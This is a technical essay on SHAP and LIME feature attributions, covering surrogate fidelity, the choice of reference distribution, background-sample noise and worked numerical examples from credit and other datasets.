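SHAP could have been included in the one test that needed only attributions. This test used shallow decision trees as $f$, and Lahiri and Edakunni measured what share of the features on the path of $x$ through the tree were in the top half of each method's attributions. The shares on the breast, heart and Pima data were 72%, 81% and 98% for LIME, and 75%, 82% and 82% for Lahiri and Edakunni's own method.

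### Other surrogates can use SHAP's inputs

The earlier function with a jump, from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, is simple enough that we can work out what would have happened in the fidelity tests. It equals $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, and the features are independent standard normals. At $x=(a,2)$ with $a$ positive, $v$ is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 2 when only one is known and 8 when both are known, so both Shapley values are 3.75.

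With two features, KernelSHAP gives both single-feature coalitions the same weight. Half of its synthetic inputs therefore have the form $(a,z_2)$, where the output is $2z_2^2$. The other half have the form $(z_1,2)$, where the output is 8 or −4 with equal probability. Overall, the output has mean 2 and variance 22.

They are ordinary rows, so any surrogate that takes feature values can train on them. For example, a decision tree with a single split at $x_1=0$ predicts 4 on the positive side and −4 on the other, with a mean squared error of 10. It scores $\sqrt{10/22}\approx0.67$ on Lahiri and Edakunni's regression measure. If the task is to predict only the sign of the output, the tree is always right.

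So SHAP's generator could have had its own column in the benchmark. The resulting surrogates might not be good explanations, because all of these inputs lie on two lines through $x$, but the benchmark could have reported that finding.

### SHAP's surrogate can't use other generators' inputs

SHAP's surrogate takes a coalition as input, so running it on a row $z$ from another generator requires first turning the row into a coalition. The obvious rule is to mark feature $i$ as present if $z_i=x_i$ and absent otherwise.

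If the features are continuous and the other generator draws fresh values, no value will match $x$ exactly. Every row then becomes the empty coalition, for which

$$g(0,\dots,0)=\phi_0=v(\varnothing).$$

The surrogate returns the same number for every row, however close the row is to $x$.

Training fails in the same way, because the regression would receive 500 copies of the same all-zero input and could estimate only its intercept. LIME's software includes $x$ itself among its rows, as a row of ones, but that row would determine only the sum of the attributions, not how to divide it among the features.

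A constant surrogate can score badly or well, depending on the metric. Suppose $x=(3,2)$ in the example with the jump, and LIME samples around $x$ with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature. The outputs average about 10, while $g$ always returns 0.5. Its standardised error is about 1.5, which is worse than guessing the average. But if the metric is how often the signs match, $g$ scores 99.9%, because its constant is positive and so are nearly all the outputs near $x$. Neither calculation uses the attributions, so neither score evaluates them.

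Exact matches do occur with categorical features, but the output of $g$ can still differ from the model's. In the earlier renting example, the model outputs 1 for applicants who rent and have missed a payment, and 0 for everyone else. An applicant who has done neither shares no values with $x$, so the rule gives the empty coalition. The model outputs 0 for this applicant, but with whole background rows $g$ outputs 0.40, the average over everyone. The outputs differ because SHAP treats an absent feature's value as unknown, while this applicant's values are known and differ from those of $x$. The two outputs agree if the reference distribution is a single baseline applicant who neither rents nor has missed a payment, since $g$ then also outputs 0.

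One could loosen the rule and count a feature as present if its value falls in the same bin as in $x$, as LIME does by default. The surrogate's output would then vary across rows, but it would often be wrong. With quartile bins and $x=(3,2)$, both features of $x$ are in the top bin, so $g$ returns 8 for every row with both features in their top bins, although $f$ averages about 3.7 on such rows. Refitting the attributions to the binned inputs would reduce the error, but the new attributions would no longer be the SHAP values one set out to test.

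### Two errors in one score

The one remaining cell of the grid pairs SHAP's surrogate with SHAP's own inputs. The surrogate runs there without trouble, but its score is hard to interpret.

Draw a coalition $S$ with KernelSHAP's probabilities, fill in the absent features from $r$ to get a row $z$, and compare $f(z)$ with $g(S)$. The error is the sum of two parts:

$$f(z)-g(S)=\bigl(f(z)-v(S)\bigr)+\bigl(v(S)-g(S)\bigr).$$

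Within a coalition, $v(S)-g(S)$ is fixed and $f(z)-v(S)$ averages to zero, since $v(S)$ is the average of $f(z)$. The product of the two parts therefore disappears from the expected squared error, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(z)-g(S))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[(v(S)-g(S))^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_r(f(z)\mid S)\bigr].$$

The misfit, $\mathbb{E}_S[(v(S)-g(S))^2]$, is the mean squared error of the linear function $g$ over coalitions. The variance term measures how much the model's output changes with the values that SHAP fills in. It doesn't contain $g$, so no surrogate whose only input is the coalition can reduce it, even one with every possible interaction term.

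For the function with a jump, $\phi_0$ is 0.5, so $g$ outputs 0.5 + 3.75 = 4.25 for either feature alone.

| Known feature | $v$ | $g$ | Squared misfit | Variance from filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 4.25 | 5.06 | 8 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 4.25 | 5.06 | 36 |
| Average | | | 5.06 | 22 |

The total error is 27.06, and about 81% of it comes from the filling-in. On Lahiri and Edakunni's regression measure, SHAP's surrogate scores $\sqrt{27.06/22}\approx1.11$, worse than a constant guess. Still, 3.75 is exactly the Shapley value of each feature. No other function of the coalition could do better than a constant either, because $v$ is 2 for both coalitions. The tree with one split scored 0.67 on the same rows because it could use the sign of $x_1$, which SHAP's surrogate doesn't receive when $x_1$ is absent.

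Counting matching labels has the same problem. The output is always positive when $x_1$ is known, but only half the time when only $x_2$ is known, so a surrogate that gives one answer per coalition can match at most 75% of the signs.

The variance term doesn't affect the coefficients, so one can fit $g$ to either coalition averages or single rows. But the loss, as a measure of fidelity, is 5.06 for the averages and 27.06 for the single rows.

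Changing the reference distribution changes both terms. For example, if a single baseline row replaces the normal distribution, there is only one way to fill in each coalition, so the variance is zero.

| Reference distribution | Misfit | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 5.06 | 22 | 27.06 |
| Single row (−1, 1) | 20.25 | 0 | 20.25 |
| Single row (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

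The last row of the table has a perfect fidelity score. The baseline (1, 1) is on the same side of the jump as $x$, so the comparison never crosses the jump, and $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0. An analyst who chose a reference distribution by fidelity would choose this one and conclude that $x_1$ doesn't matter. That is correct relative to this baseline, but it leaves out the jump, which is the most conspicuous thing about the function.

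Researchers who estimate the conditional $v$ already use a score that splits in a similar way. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) divides Frye and colleagues' score into the error of the estimated $v$ and a constant that no estimation method can change. The score can rank methods because they all share this constant, but it can't show how close they are to the optimum because the constant is unknown. In a grid with several data generators, each generator would have its own constant, so scores from different columns wouldn't be comparable.

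### Is there a surrogate over real inputs?

Both obstacles arise because $g$ takes coalitions. They would disappear if SHAP values also defined a function of incomes and loan amounts, which one could run on any row. For some models they do. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, connect SHAP with generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature:

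$$f(x)=c+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_M(x_M).$$

The curves can have any shape, but the features don't interact. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if $f$ has this form and $v$ is marginal, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is the height of its curve at $x_i$ minus the curve's average, even if the features are dependent. To check this in practice, they trained such a model on US census data and ran the standard KernelSHAP software on it. The SHAP values for one feature, a code for the area where a person works, fell almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

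With the conditional $v$, the result also requires independent features. In the earlier example, where $f(x)=x_1$ and the features have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional attributions are $x_1-0.4x_2$ for the first feature and $0.4x_2$ for the second. The first feature's attribution depends on $x_2$, so it can't be a curve in $x_1$, even though the model depends only on $x_1$.

A single explanation gives only one point on each feature's curve. *InstaSHAP* (2025) illustrates this with the function $\cos(2\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$. At $x_1=1/4$ the first feature's attribution is 0, but only because the cosine crosses zero there. Reconstructing the curve takes many explanations at different values of $x_1$.

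The same SHAP values can get a perfect fidelity score or one as bad as a constant guess, depending on whether one takes them to define $g$ or the sum of the reconstructed curves. Suppose $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, with independent standard normal features and $x=(1,1)$. Both attributions are 1, and $g$ matches $v$ on every coalition, so the misfit is zero. But the standardised error of $g$ on SHAP's synthetic inputs is 1, the same as for a constant guess, because all of the variance from filling in absent features remains. The sum of the two curves is $x_1+x_2$, which has no error anywhere.

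This doesn't work once features interact. In the example with the jump, the first feature's attribution is 3.75 at $x=(a,2)$ but 1.5 at $x=(a,1)$, so no single curve in $x_1$ can give both. According to Bordt and von Luxburg, Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its features. At $(a,2)$ each feature contributes 1.5 on its own and the interaction contributes 4.5, so each feature's attribution is 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75. Dropping the interaction and keeping the curves would give a function that runs on any row, but at $(a,2)$ it returns 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.5, while the model outputs 8. That function isn't SHAP's surrogate, because SHAP's surrogate always matches the prediction being explained.

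Recomputing the SHAP values for every test row and adding them up always gives a perfect score, because the attributions for a row $z$ sum to $f(z)-\phi_0$ by construction. The same is true of any other attribution method whose scores sum to that total. The procedure only reproduces $f$, and it takes much more computation than evaluating $f$ directly.

Bordt and von Luxburg extend SHAP with interaction terms of increasing order. When all the terms are included, the explanation is an exact decomposition of $f$ over real inputs. The order needed depends on the model, and in one of their examples, a random forest that predicts income needs very high orders. Lahiri and Edakunni also used random forests in their fidelity tests on public datasets, so ordinary SHAP values probably wouldn't have given them a usable surrogate over real inputs.

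Another question is whether SHAP should be expected to imitate $f$ near $x$. Bordt and von Luxburg write that Shapley values "do not perform any kind of local function approximation". *Regional Explanations* (2026) proves that, for models made of separate linear pieces, the Shapley values at $x$ can depend on pieces that the model doesn't use at $x$. The example with the jump behaves the same way, although it isn't linear. Changing the function from $-x_2^2$ to $-3x_2^2$ for negative $x_1$ raises the first feature's attribution at $(3,2)$ from 3.75 to 6.25. The model's outputs for positive $x_1$ stay the same, so a surrogate fitted closely around $x$ would hardly change. Local fidelity is a reasonable test for a method meant to describe the model near $x$, but SHAP compares $x$ with the whole reference distribution.

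### What the modular frameworks separate

The strongest case against Lahiri and Edakunni comes from frameworks that split explanation methods into interchangeable parts. Covert and colleagues call their three choices (removal, model behaviour and summary) "independent of one another" and add that any combination is possible. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter version of the same work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) arrange existing methods in a grid of removal and summary choices, into which SHAP fits easily, and argue that every empty cell is a viable new method.

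The earlier examples support them. For the fraud alarm, changing only the weights on coalitions gave each feature a score of 1/4, 1/3 or 1, depending on the weights. The table of baselines above keeps the Shapley kernel and changes $r$ instead. Every combination of weights and $r$ is well defined, and each difference in the attributions has a known cause.

The cells of Covert and colleagues' removal grid contain explanations, while those of Lahiri and Edakunni's grid contain fidelity scores. In the removal grid, the summary depends only on $v$, a list with one number per coalition, and not on which rows produced those numbers. Computing a fidelity score requires the rows themselves. The choice of $r$ then determines which rows are in the test, how much their outputs vary within each coalition, and the target $v(S)$ that $g$ was fitted to.

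LIME's surrogate is different in this respect, at least in the version that Lahiri and Edakunni tested. Changing its generator changes which rows are in the test, but the correct answer for any given row is still $f(z)$. SHAP's surrogate has to give one answer for a whole coalition, and the best answer depends on the generator. (Covert and colleagues' own experiments likewise found that scores based on removing features favour explanations that remove them in the same way.)

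Clement Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's framework has two parts, data sampling and explanation generation, which roughly correspond to Lahiri and Edakunni's two axes. Sokol and colleagues' later framework locates the problem more precisely by adding a third part, the interpretable representation, which translates between actual rows and the simplified inputs that the surrogate takes. They describe the three parts as independent modules but warn that each choice can limit the options for the others.

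SHAP uses coalitions as its representation, which severely limits the choice of surrogate and data generator. Sokol and colleagues recommend a one-to-one mapping between simplified inputs and rows. Marginal SHAP on continuous data does not meet this condition in either direction. Many rows correspond to the same coalition, which produces the variance term, and a row from another generator has no coalition unless a rule treats values that differ from the explained instance's as unknown.

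For tabular data, Sokol and colleagues suggest sampling actual rows first and then converting them to simplified inputs, which avoids having to turn simplified inputs back into rows. This helps LIME, because every value falls into some bin, but not SHAP, because a continuous value drawn independently of $x$ will almost never match the corresponding value in $x$.

SHAP's surrogate, weights and reference distribution can be changed separately, so Lahiri and Edakunni were wrong if they meant otherwise. But no score in their grid could have measured the fidelity of SHAP's surrogate independently of its generator, so they were right about the score they wanted to compute. They could still have tested other surrogates on SHAP's inputs and compared SHAP's attributions with LIME's on the shallow decision trees.

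The difficulty also depends on the data. Suppose the input is a sentence of ten different words, and removing a feature means deleting a word. Each coalition then corresponds to exactly one shortened sentence, so filling in missing features adds no variance. LIME and KernelSHAP can run the model on the same sentences and fit their surrogates to the same vectors of ones and zeros. Without LIME's complexity penalty, the two methods differ only in how they weight each sentence, and either surrogate can be tested on the other's inputs.

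## What happens when only the reference distribution changes

The source of values for absent features is the easiest part of SHAP to replace. One can change the background data while keeping the model, the linear form of $g$ and the Shapley kernel fixed, and see how the attributions change. Several studies have done this or something close to it, but their results need careful interpretation because attributions can change for three different reasons.

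A hypothetical loan model outputs 1 for applicants who have missed a payment and 0 for everyone else, and 10% of applicants have missed one. For an applicant who never has, the output is 0 and the average across all applicants is 0.10, so the missed-payment feature gets a score of −0.10.

- Sampling noise: with 100 random background rows instead of the whole population, the share of missed payments varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About two-thirds of the time the score lands between −0.07 and −0.13. More rows bring it closer to −0.10.
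- A new target: if the background rows come only from applicants with heavy debts, 20% of whom have missed a payment, the score is −0.20. More rows of this kind bring the estimate closer to −0.20, not −0.10.
- A retrained model: another training run might give a model that outputs 0.8 instead of 1 after a missed payment. The score is then −0.08, however many background rows one uses.

Only the sampling noise is an error in the usual sense, because a score of −0.20 is correct for the heavily indebted comparison group and −0.08 is correct for the retrained model.

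### Repeated runs on the same model

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations vary between runs. They trained five types of model on four main datasets, two about credit, one about diabetes and one about income. They held each model fixed and explained every test prediction five times, with a new set of 100 background rows each time. The five runs give ten pairs to compare per prediction. The table shows how often the top-ranked feature changed on three of the datasets, for KernelSHAP explanations of a transformer (a neural network, here adapted to tabular data).

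| Dataset | Features | Predictions explained | Top feature differs between two runs | Top feature differs somewhere in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, a borrower who asked twice for the main reason behind a prediction would get two different answers about 43% of the time. The model predicts serious payment problems within two years, which only 6.7% of borrowers had. Hwang and colleagues suggest that slight shifts reorder the features because their scores are so small and close together. The average scores fit this explanation, though the researchers didn't measure the gaps between scores within individual explanations.

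KernelSHAP may also add noise by sampling coalitions. The random seed that should have controlled this sampling had no effect, so Hwang and colleagues don't attribute all the variation to the background rows. How much this matters depends on the dataset. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, and the limit of 1,024 coalitions was enough to cover every coalition, so the 42.9% should come from the background rows alone.

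German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, so sampling both the background and the coalitions adds noise. When the background was fixed as the whole training set, changes in the top three features almost disappeared on Diabetes. On German Credit, they remained in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks, presumably because of the coalition sampling.

The combined noise can make the explanation of a confident prediction unstable. The transformer gave one applicant in this dataset a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk. Over five runs, the score for the amount of credit ranged from 0.018 to 0.088 and its rank from first to sixth, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

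Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did, but on the two large ones it changed them less. This makes sense if models trained on a few hundred rows can differ considerably between seeds, while those trained on tens of thousands mostly don't.

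Studies often mix the effect of changing the reference distribution with the effect of changing the model. *RoSHAP* (2026) reviews work that summarises SHAP values over repeated resampling or cross-validation folds. Each fold normally trains a new model, so the spread of the scores includes real differences between models. Testing whether 100 background rows are enough requires holding the model fixed.

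### More rows or better ones

A hundred rows is a common choice. Hwang and colleagues picked it because SHAP's tutorials use it widely. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of unwanted signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, cites a range of 100 to 1,000 from SHAP's documentation. It used 250 rows because adding more didn't make the results more reliable.

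Computing time is the main reason to stop there. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with 100 background rows and about 1,000 coalitions means running the model on more than 900 million synthetic inputs. This took Hwang and colleagues about a day on one graphics card, and they had to do it five times.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested backgrounds of 100 to 1,000 rows on a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each size. They used SHAP's deep-learning explainer, which doesn't sample coalitions, so only the background varied. The variance of most features' scores fell roughly tenfold from 100 to 1,000 rows, as expected when averaging over ten times as many rows.

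The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked 21 features by their total absolute scores over 13,476 admissions, which should remove much of the noise. They scored pairs of rankings by how often neighbouring features kept the same order, with 1 for identical rankings. The average rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important features changed rank less than those in the middle. On Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the transformer's top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and still in 19% with 1,600.

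So the number of background rows needed depends on how small a difference between scores one needs to detect. In the missed-payment example, the standard deviation of the score is $0.3/\sqrt K$ with $K$ background rows. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 3,600 rows, which would be excessive if the next feature's score were −0.02 and barely enough if it were −0.09.

Another option is to choose the rows more carefully. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) use kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small subset of rows whose averages match those of the full data for a wide family of smooth functions. They bound the change in $v(S)$ by a constant times a measure of the distance between the two sets of rows, so $v(S)$ changes little if the subset represents the data well.

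In tests on five datasets, the selected rows reduced the error of SHAP values by 20% to 45% compared with random subsets of the same size. For KernelSHAP on Give Me Some Credit, the reduction was 39%. Across a wider set of experiments, random sampling often needed two to three times as many rows to do equally well.

That is a useful saving, but it doesn't make rankings reliable. When Hwang and colleagues tried the method with 100 rows, the transformer's top feature on Give Me Some Credit still differed in 32.0% of pairs, compared with 42.9% for random rows. On German Credit and Diabetes, it differed slightly more often than with random rows. A better sample reduces the error in the scores, but the remaining error can still change the order of two features with nearly equal scores.

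### A stable background with a different target

K-means clustering seems to remove the noise. It divides the training data into, say, 100 clusters and represents each by its average. Hwang and colleagues tested a version that then moves each coordinate of that average to the nearest value that occurs in the data, and their results hardly varied between runs.

But averaging loses information. Suppose that in the missed-payment example the clusters depend mostly on income and debt, so that about 10% of the applicants in each cluster have missed a payment. Each cluster's average is then about 0.1, which is rounded to 0, the nearest value in the data. The compressed background contains no missed payments, so the feature's score is 0 in every run. With random rows, the score would vary between runs but average −0.10.

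Hwang and colleagues checked for this by comparing each explanation with one that used the whole training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores was 0.026 to 0.051 with k-means and 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows, depending on the type of model. With k-means, 78% to 90% of comparisons exceeded the threshold for a change in the top three features. That threshold came from simulated rankings, but replacing just one of the three features was enough to exceed it.

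The model itself may have changed in some of these comparisons. Two explanations of the same prediction should have the same total when the base value is included, but for some neural networks the totals differed, by as much as 0.216 for the transformer on Give Me Some Credit. The decision tree's totals matched, and its top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 6% with random rows and 16% with kernel thinning. The k-means result therefore doesn't depend on the cases where the model may have changed.

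Hwang and colleagues say that a compressed background "defines a different target", and they measure divergence from the full-data explanation without calling it a mistake. Formally they are right, since the k-means scores are valid Shapley values for another $v$. But most people who compress their background data want a faster answer to the original question. For them the difference is an error, and rerunning the explanation won't reveal it.

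The same cluster centres can define two different targets. KernelSHAP weights each centre by the size of its cluster, while the permutation explainer in this study gave all centres equal weight, so a cluster of 10 applicants counted as much as a cluster of 900.

Switching to a conditional reference distribution is a more deliberate change of target. In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues held two neural networks fixed and compared repeated conditional and marginal estimates for them on the diabetes data.

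| Model | Reference distribution | Top feature differs between two runs | Same top three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Conditional | 5.2% | 85.7% |
| Transformer | Marginal | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Simpler neural network | Conditional | 5.8% | 82.2% |
| Simpler neural network | Marginal | 9.0% | 80.1% |

The conditional estimates varied less, but they used 1,000 random draws, while the marginal ones used 100 background rows. The extra draws alone could explain the difference. These figures also compare each method only with itself, so they don't show how far the conditional explanations were from the marginal ones.

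Sometimes the right target is unknown because nobody knows the population's exact distribution. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes considering a region of possible distributions and reporting each feature's lowest and highest scores across it. If the share of applicants who missed a payment could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, that feature's score lies between −0.20 and −0.05. More background rows from the same biased source wouldn't narrow that range.

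Lee and colleagues argue that using the training data rather than the full dataset as the reference has a negligible effect unless the two distributions differ substantially. That seems right for a random split of one dataset. But the argument doesn't cover summarizing the data with k-means, which can change the distribution a lot even though it starts from the same rows.

### Weighting background rows by their distance from $x$

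Neighbourhood SHAP, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose as a complement to ordinary SHAP, changes the target on purpose. It compares $x$ with similar inputs instead of the whole population. Each background row $b_i$ gets a weight $d_i$ that shrinks with its distance $D$ from $x$:

$$v_\sigma(S)=\frac{\sum_i d_i\,f(x_S,b_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i d_i},\qquad d_i=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,b_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

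Ordinary marginal SHAP is the case where every $d_i$ is 1. The Shapley kernel, the linear function $g$ and the axioms stay the same.

As the bandwidth $\sigma$ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the result approaches ordinary SHAP. As $\sigma$ shrinks, only rows very close to $x$ count. If $f$ is continuous at $x$ and there are enough such rows, $v_\sigma(S)$ approaches $f(x)$ for every coalition, so all the attributions approach zero. With a finite table, the attributions usually don't approach zero, because the nearest row eventually gets all the weight and the result is the single-baseline SHAP values for that row.

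The attributions add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the local average, which is often smaller than the difference from the population average. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore rescale the scores before comparing them across bandwidths. Changing $\sigma$ takes little computation because it changes only the weights of the synthetic inputs. After running the model once on those inputs, one can plot every attribution against the bandwidth.

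The table below shows the effect of the weights for the function with a jump. It compares ordinary SHAP's constant 3.75 with the exact neighbourhood values at $x=(x_1,2)$ for $\sigma^2=0.5$, when both features are independent and standard normal.

| $x_1$ | Feature 1, ordinary | Feature 1, neighbourhood | Feature 2, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
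| 1 | 3.75 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 2.48 |

Right next to the jump, the first feature gets even more credit than before, because the neighbours' second feature is also close to 2, where the jump is large. At $x_1=3$, the first feature gets no credit because nearly all the weighted neighbours are on the same side of the jump. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found this pattern in their simulation.

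The new target also increases sampling noise. At $(0.01,2)$ with this bandwidth, 100 background rows carry about as much information as nine equally weighted ones. At $(3,2)$, a few rows have nearly all the weight. In their supplement, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also find highly variable scores at extreme inputs when the bandwidth is small. As one remedy, they suggest choosing $\sigma$ so that the closest quarter of the rows gets no more than three-quarters of the weight.

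The paper's main definition measures distance using only the absent features, so the weights change with the coalition. The regression formula in the supplement measures distance using the whole row, so each row keeps the same weight for every coalition. Only the whole-row version is ordinary marginal SHAP with a new background distribution.

The two versions can give different attributions when features are correlated. For the earlier model $f(x)=x_1$ at $x=(1,1)$, with a correlation of 0.8 and $\sigma^2=2$, whole-row weights give 0.36 to the first feature and 0 to the second, which the model doesn't use. Weights based on the absent features give 0.43 and −0.07. Whole-row weights are the better choice for someone who uses marginal SHAP so that unused features get no credit.

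Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also report scores changing sign on real data. For a model of daily bike rentals, they explained a day with a temperature of 0.82 on a normalised scale, where the median was 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score, but with a small bandwidth the score was negative. They point out that the correlation between temperature and rentals is +0.47 overall but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this temperature. This is weak support for the negative score, and it describes the data, not the model. Still, the two scores are compatible, because the day can be warm enough to have more rentals than average but too warm to have as many as slightly cooler days.

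In another test they used $g$ to predict the model's output on synthetic inputs near $x$. A small bandwidth gave lower errors than a large one on four datasets. This is mostly expected, since the small-bandwidth version was fitted to neighbours like those in the test. The result confirms that the weights work as intended, but it doesn't make Neighbourhood SHAP the better explanation for someone who wants a comparison with the population.

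The same paper also proposes Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary SHAP values of inputs near $x$. This method varies the instance being explained but uses the same reference distribution for each explanation. This could suit a feature such as body weight, which changes during the day and which people often measure inaccurately.

### New generators for LIME and SHAP

Unrealistic synthetic inputs also make explanation methods easier to deceive. *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) therefore replaces the data generators in both LIME and SHAP, and checks how much the new generators change the explanations of ordinary models.

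They trained four classifiers on each of three datasets and explained the same predictions with the original and new generators. One new generator was a variational autoencoder, one was a network of Gaussian units, and one was a forest of random trees. For SHAP, the originals were k-means centres. The measure of change was the mean absolute difference,

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl|\phi_i^{\text{new}}-\phi_i^{\text{old}}\bigr|,$$

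averaged over the test predictions. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that LIME's explanations changed considerably, while the change in SHAP's was almost negligible. Averaging their results over the four classifiers and the three generators gives:

| Dataset | Features | Change in LIME | Change in SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal risk scores) | 7 | 0.111 | 0.025 |
| condInd (artificial data) | 8 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
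| Ionosphere (radar data) | 34 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

LIME changed over four times as much as SHAP on COMPAS and three times as much on the radar data, but the two changed by practically the same amount on the artificial data. With the autoencoder, SHAP changed more than LIME for three of the four classifiers on the artificial data.

LIME is more sensitive than SHAP, likely because a new generator also changes LIME's effective weights on coalitions. In SHAP, the Shapley kernel fixes those weights, so a new generator changes only the values that replace absent features.

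The exception on the artificial data probably reflects a change in what SHAP was estimating. The autoencoder and a variant of the random forest available only for SHAP both produced rows near $x$, and they changed SHAP's scores by 0.077 and 0.042 on average. The two generators that imitated the whole training set changed them by only 0.006 and 0.012. One would expect this from Neighbourhood SHAP, where a narrower comparison group can change the scores regardless of how realistic the rows are. The pattern was much weaker on the radar data and absent on COMPAS.

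The classifiers stayed the same, so retraining can't explain the changes. But some of LIME's change may be noise, because Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja don't report how much two runs with the original generator would differ. The original SHAP background came from k-means, so a small change in SHAP's scores shows only that the new scores were close to the k-means scores. Both could be far from the scores the full data would give.

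Averaging also makes changes look smaller when there are many features. On the radar data, a mean difference of 0.013 over 34 features adds up to 0.45, which is large for a model that outputs a probability, because its attributions can't sum to more than 1.

Features can change rank even when the mean difference in scores is small. If two features score 0.031 and 0.030, lowering the first by 0.001 and raising the second by the same amount swaps them. Conversely, doubling every score produces a large mean difference without changing the order.

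Hwang and colleagues found this problem with Euclidean distance. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons that exceeded their distance threshold rounded to 0%, but the top three features changed in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and how they sampled the background. These results differ partly because the threshold is lenient. They set it by assuming that the absolute scores sum to 0.4, an average across the datasets, which gives about 0.125 for ten features. No comparison on this dataset exceeded it, even with only 25 background rows.

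Their k-means results avoid that problem because they include the distances. A Euclidean distance of $d$ between two lists of ten scores implies a mean absolute difference of at most $d/\sqrt{10}$. The distances of 0.026 to 0.051 therefore correspond to mean differences of at most 0.008 to 0.016, which is at or below the low end of the changes in SHAP that Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja call almost negligible. Yet at least one of the top three features changed in 78% to 90% of those comparisons. Scores on Give Me Some Credit are unusually close together, so the same may not have happened on the other datasets, but Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja don't report how often the ranking changed in their comparison of ordinary models. Counting how often the top feature differs between the old and new explanations would show whether it did.

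## Comparing SHAP with LIME on equal terms

An analyst who runs SHAP and LIME on the same model with default settings changes at least five things at once.

| Part | Default KernelSHAP | Default tabular LIME |
|---|---|---|
| What the surrogate sees | Whether each feature keeps its value from $x$ | Whether each feature falls in the same bin as in $x$ |
| Source of the other values | Whole background rows | A fresh draw for each column |
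| Weights | Shapley kernel, with an exact match at $x$ | A nearly flat kernel, with no exact match |
| Penalty | None in the definition | Limits the number of features |
| What the scores measure | Shares of the gap between $f(x)$ and the average output | Differences between the bin of $x$ and the other bins |

LIME also differs from SHAP in how completely it removes a feature. When SHAP treats income as absent, two applicants who differ only in income get the same $v$, because SHAP replaces both incomes with draws from the same background data. Tabular LIME draws from the bins that the applicant isn't in, so it gives lower incomes to someone in the top quarter and higher ones to someone in the bottom quarter. Because the result still depends on the applicant's actual income, Covert and colleagues conclude that tabular LIME doesn't fully remove features.

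### Four correct answers for one linear model

These differences matter even for a very simple model. Suppose the predicted risk of default is

$$f=0.30+0.01\cdot\text{loan}-0.002\cdot\text{income},$$

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The applicant wants to borrow 12 and earns 90, while the averages are 10 and 60. (All the figures are invented.) The model outputs 0.24 for this applicant and 0.28 on average.

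For a linear $f$ with weights $w_i$, marginal SHAP gives each feature $w_i(x_i-\mathbb E[x_i])$, as Lundberg and Lee showed, and a linear surrogate fitted to the raw values gives $w_i$. Default LIME, with many rows and no penalty, gives the average output in the applicant's bin minus the average in the other three bins. For the same linear $f$, this difference is $\tfrac43 w_i(m_i-\mathbb E[x_i])$, where $m_i$ is the mean of the applicant's bin. We take those means to be 12 for the loan and 100 for income.

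| Method | Loan | Income | Comparison behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate on raw values | +0.01 | −0.002 | One thousand dollars more |
| Marginal SHAP | +0.02 | −0.06 | The average applicant |
| Default LIME | +0.03 | −0.11 | Applicants in the other bins |
| SHAP with a baseline of zero | +0.12 | −0.18 | Someone with no loan and no income |

The raw surrogate ranks the loan first, while the other three methods rank income first. The example has no interactions or sampling noise, and every score is correct for its own comparison. If income were measured in tens of thousands, the raw surrogate would also rank income first.

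In this example, multiplying each raw coefficient by $x_i-\mathbb E[x_i]$ converts it to the SHAP value. There is generally no such conversion when $f$ is nonlinear, so a difference between default scores could come from any row of the first table.

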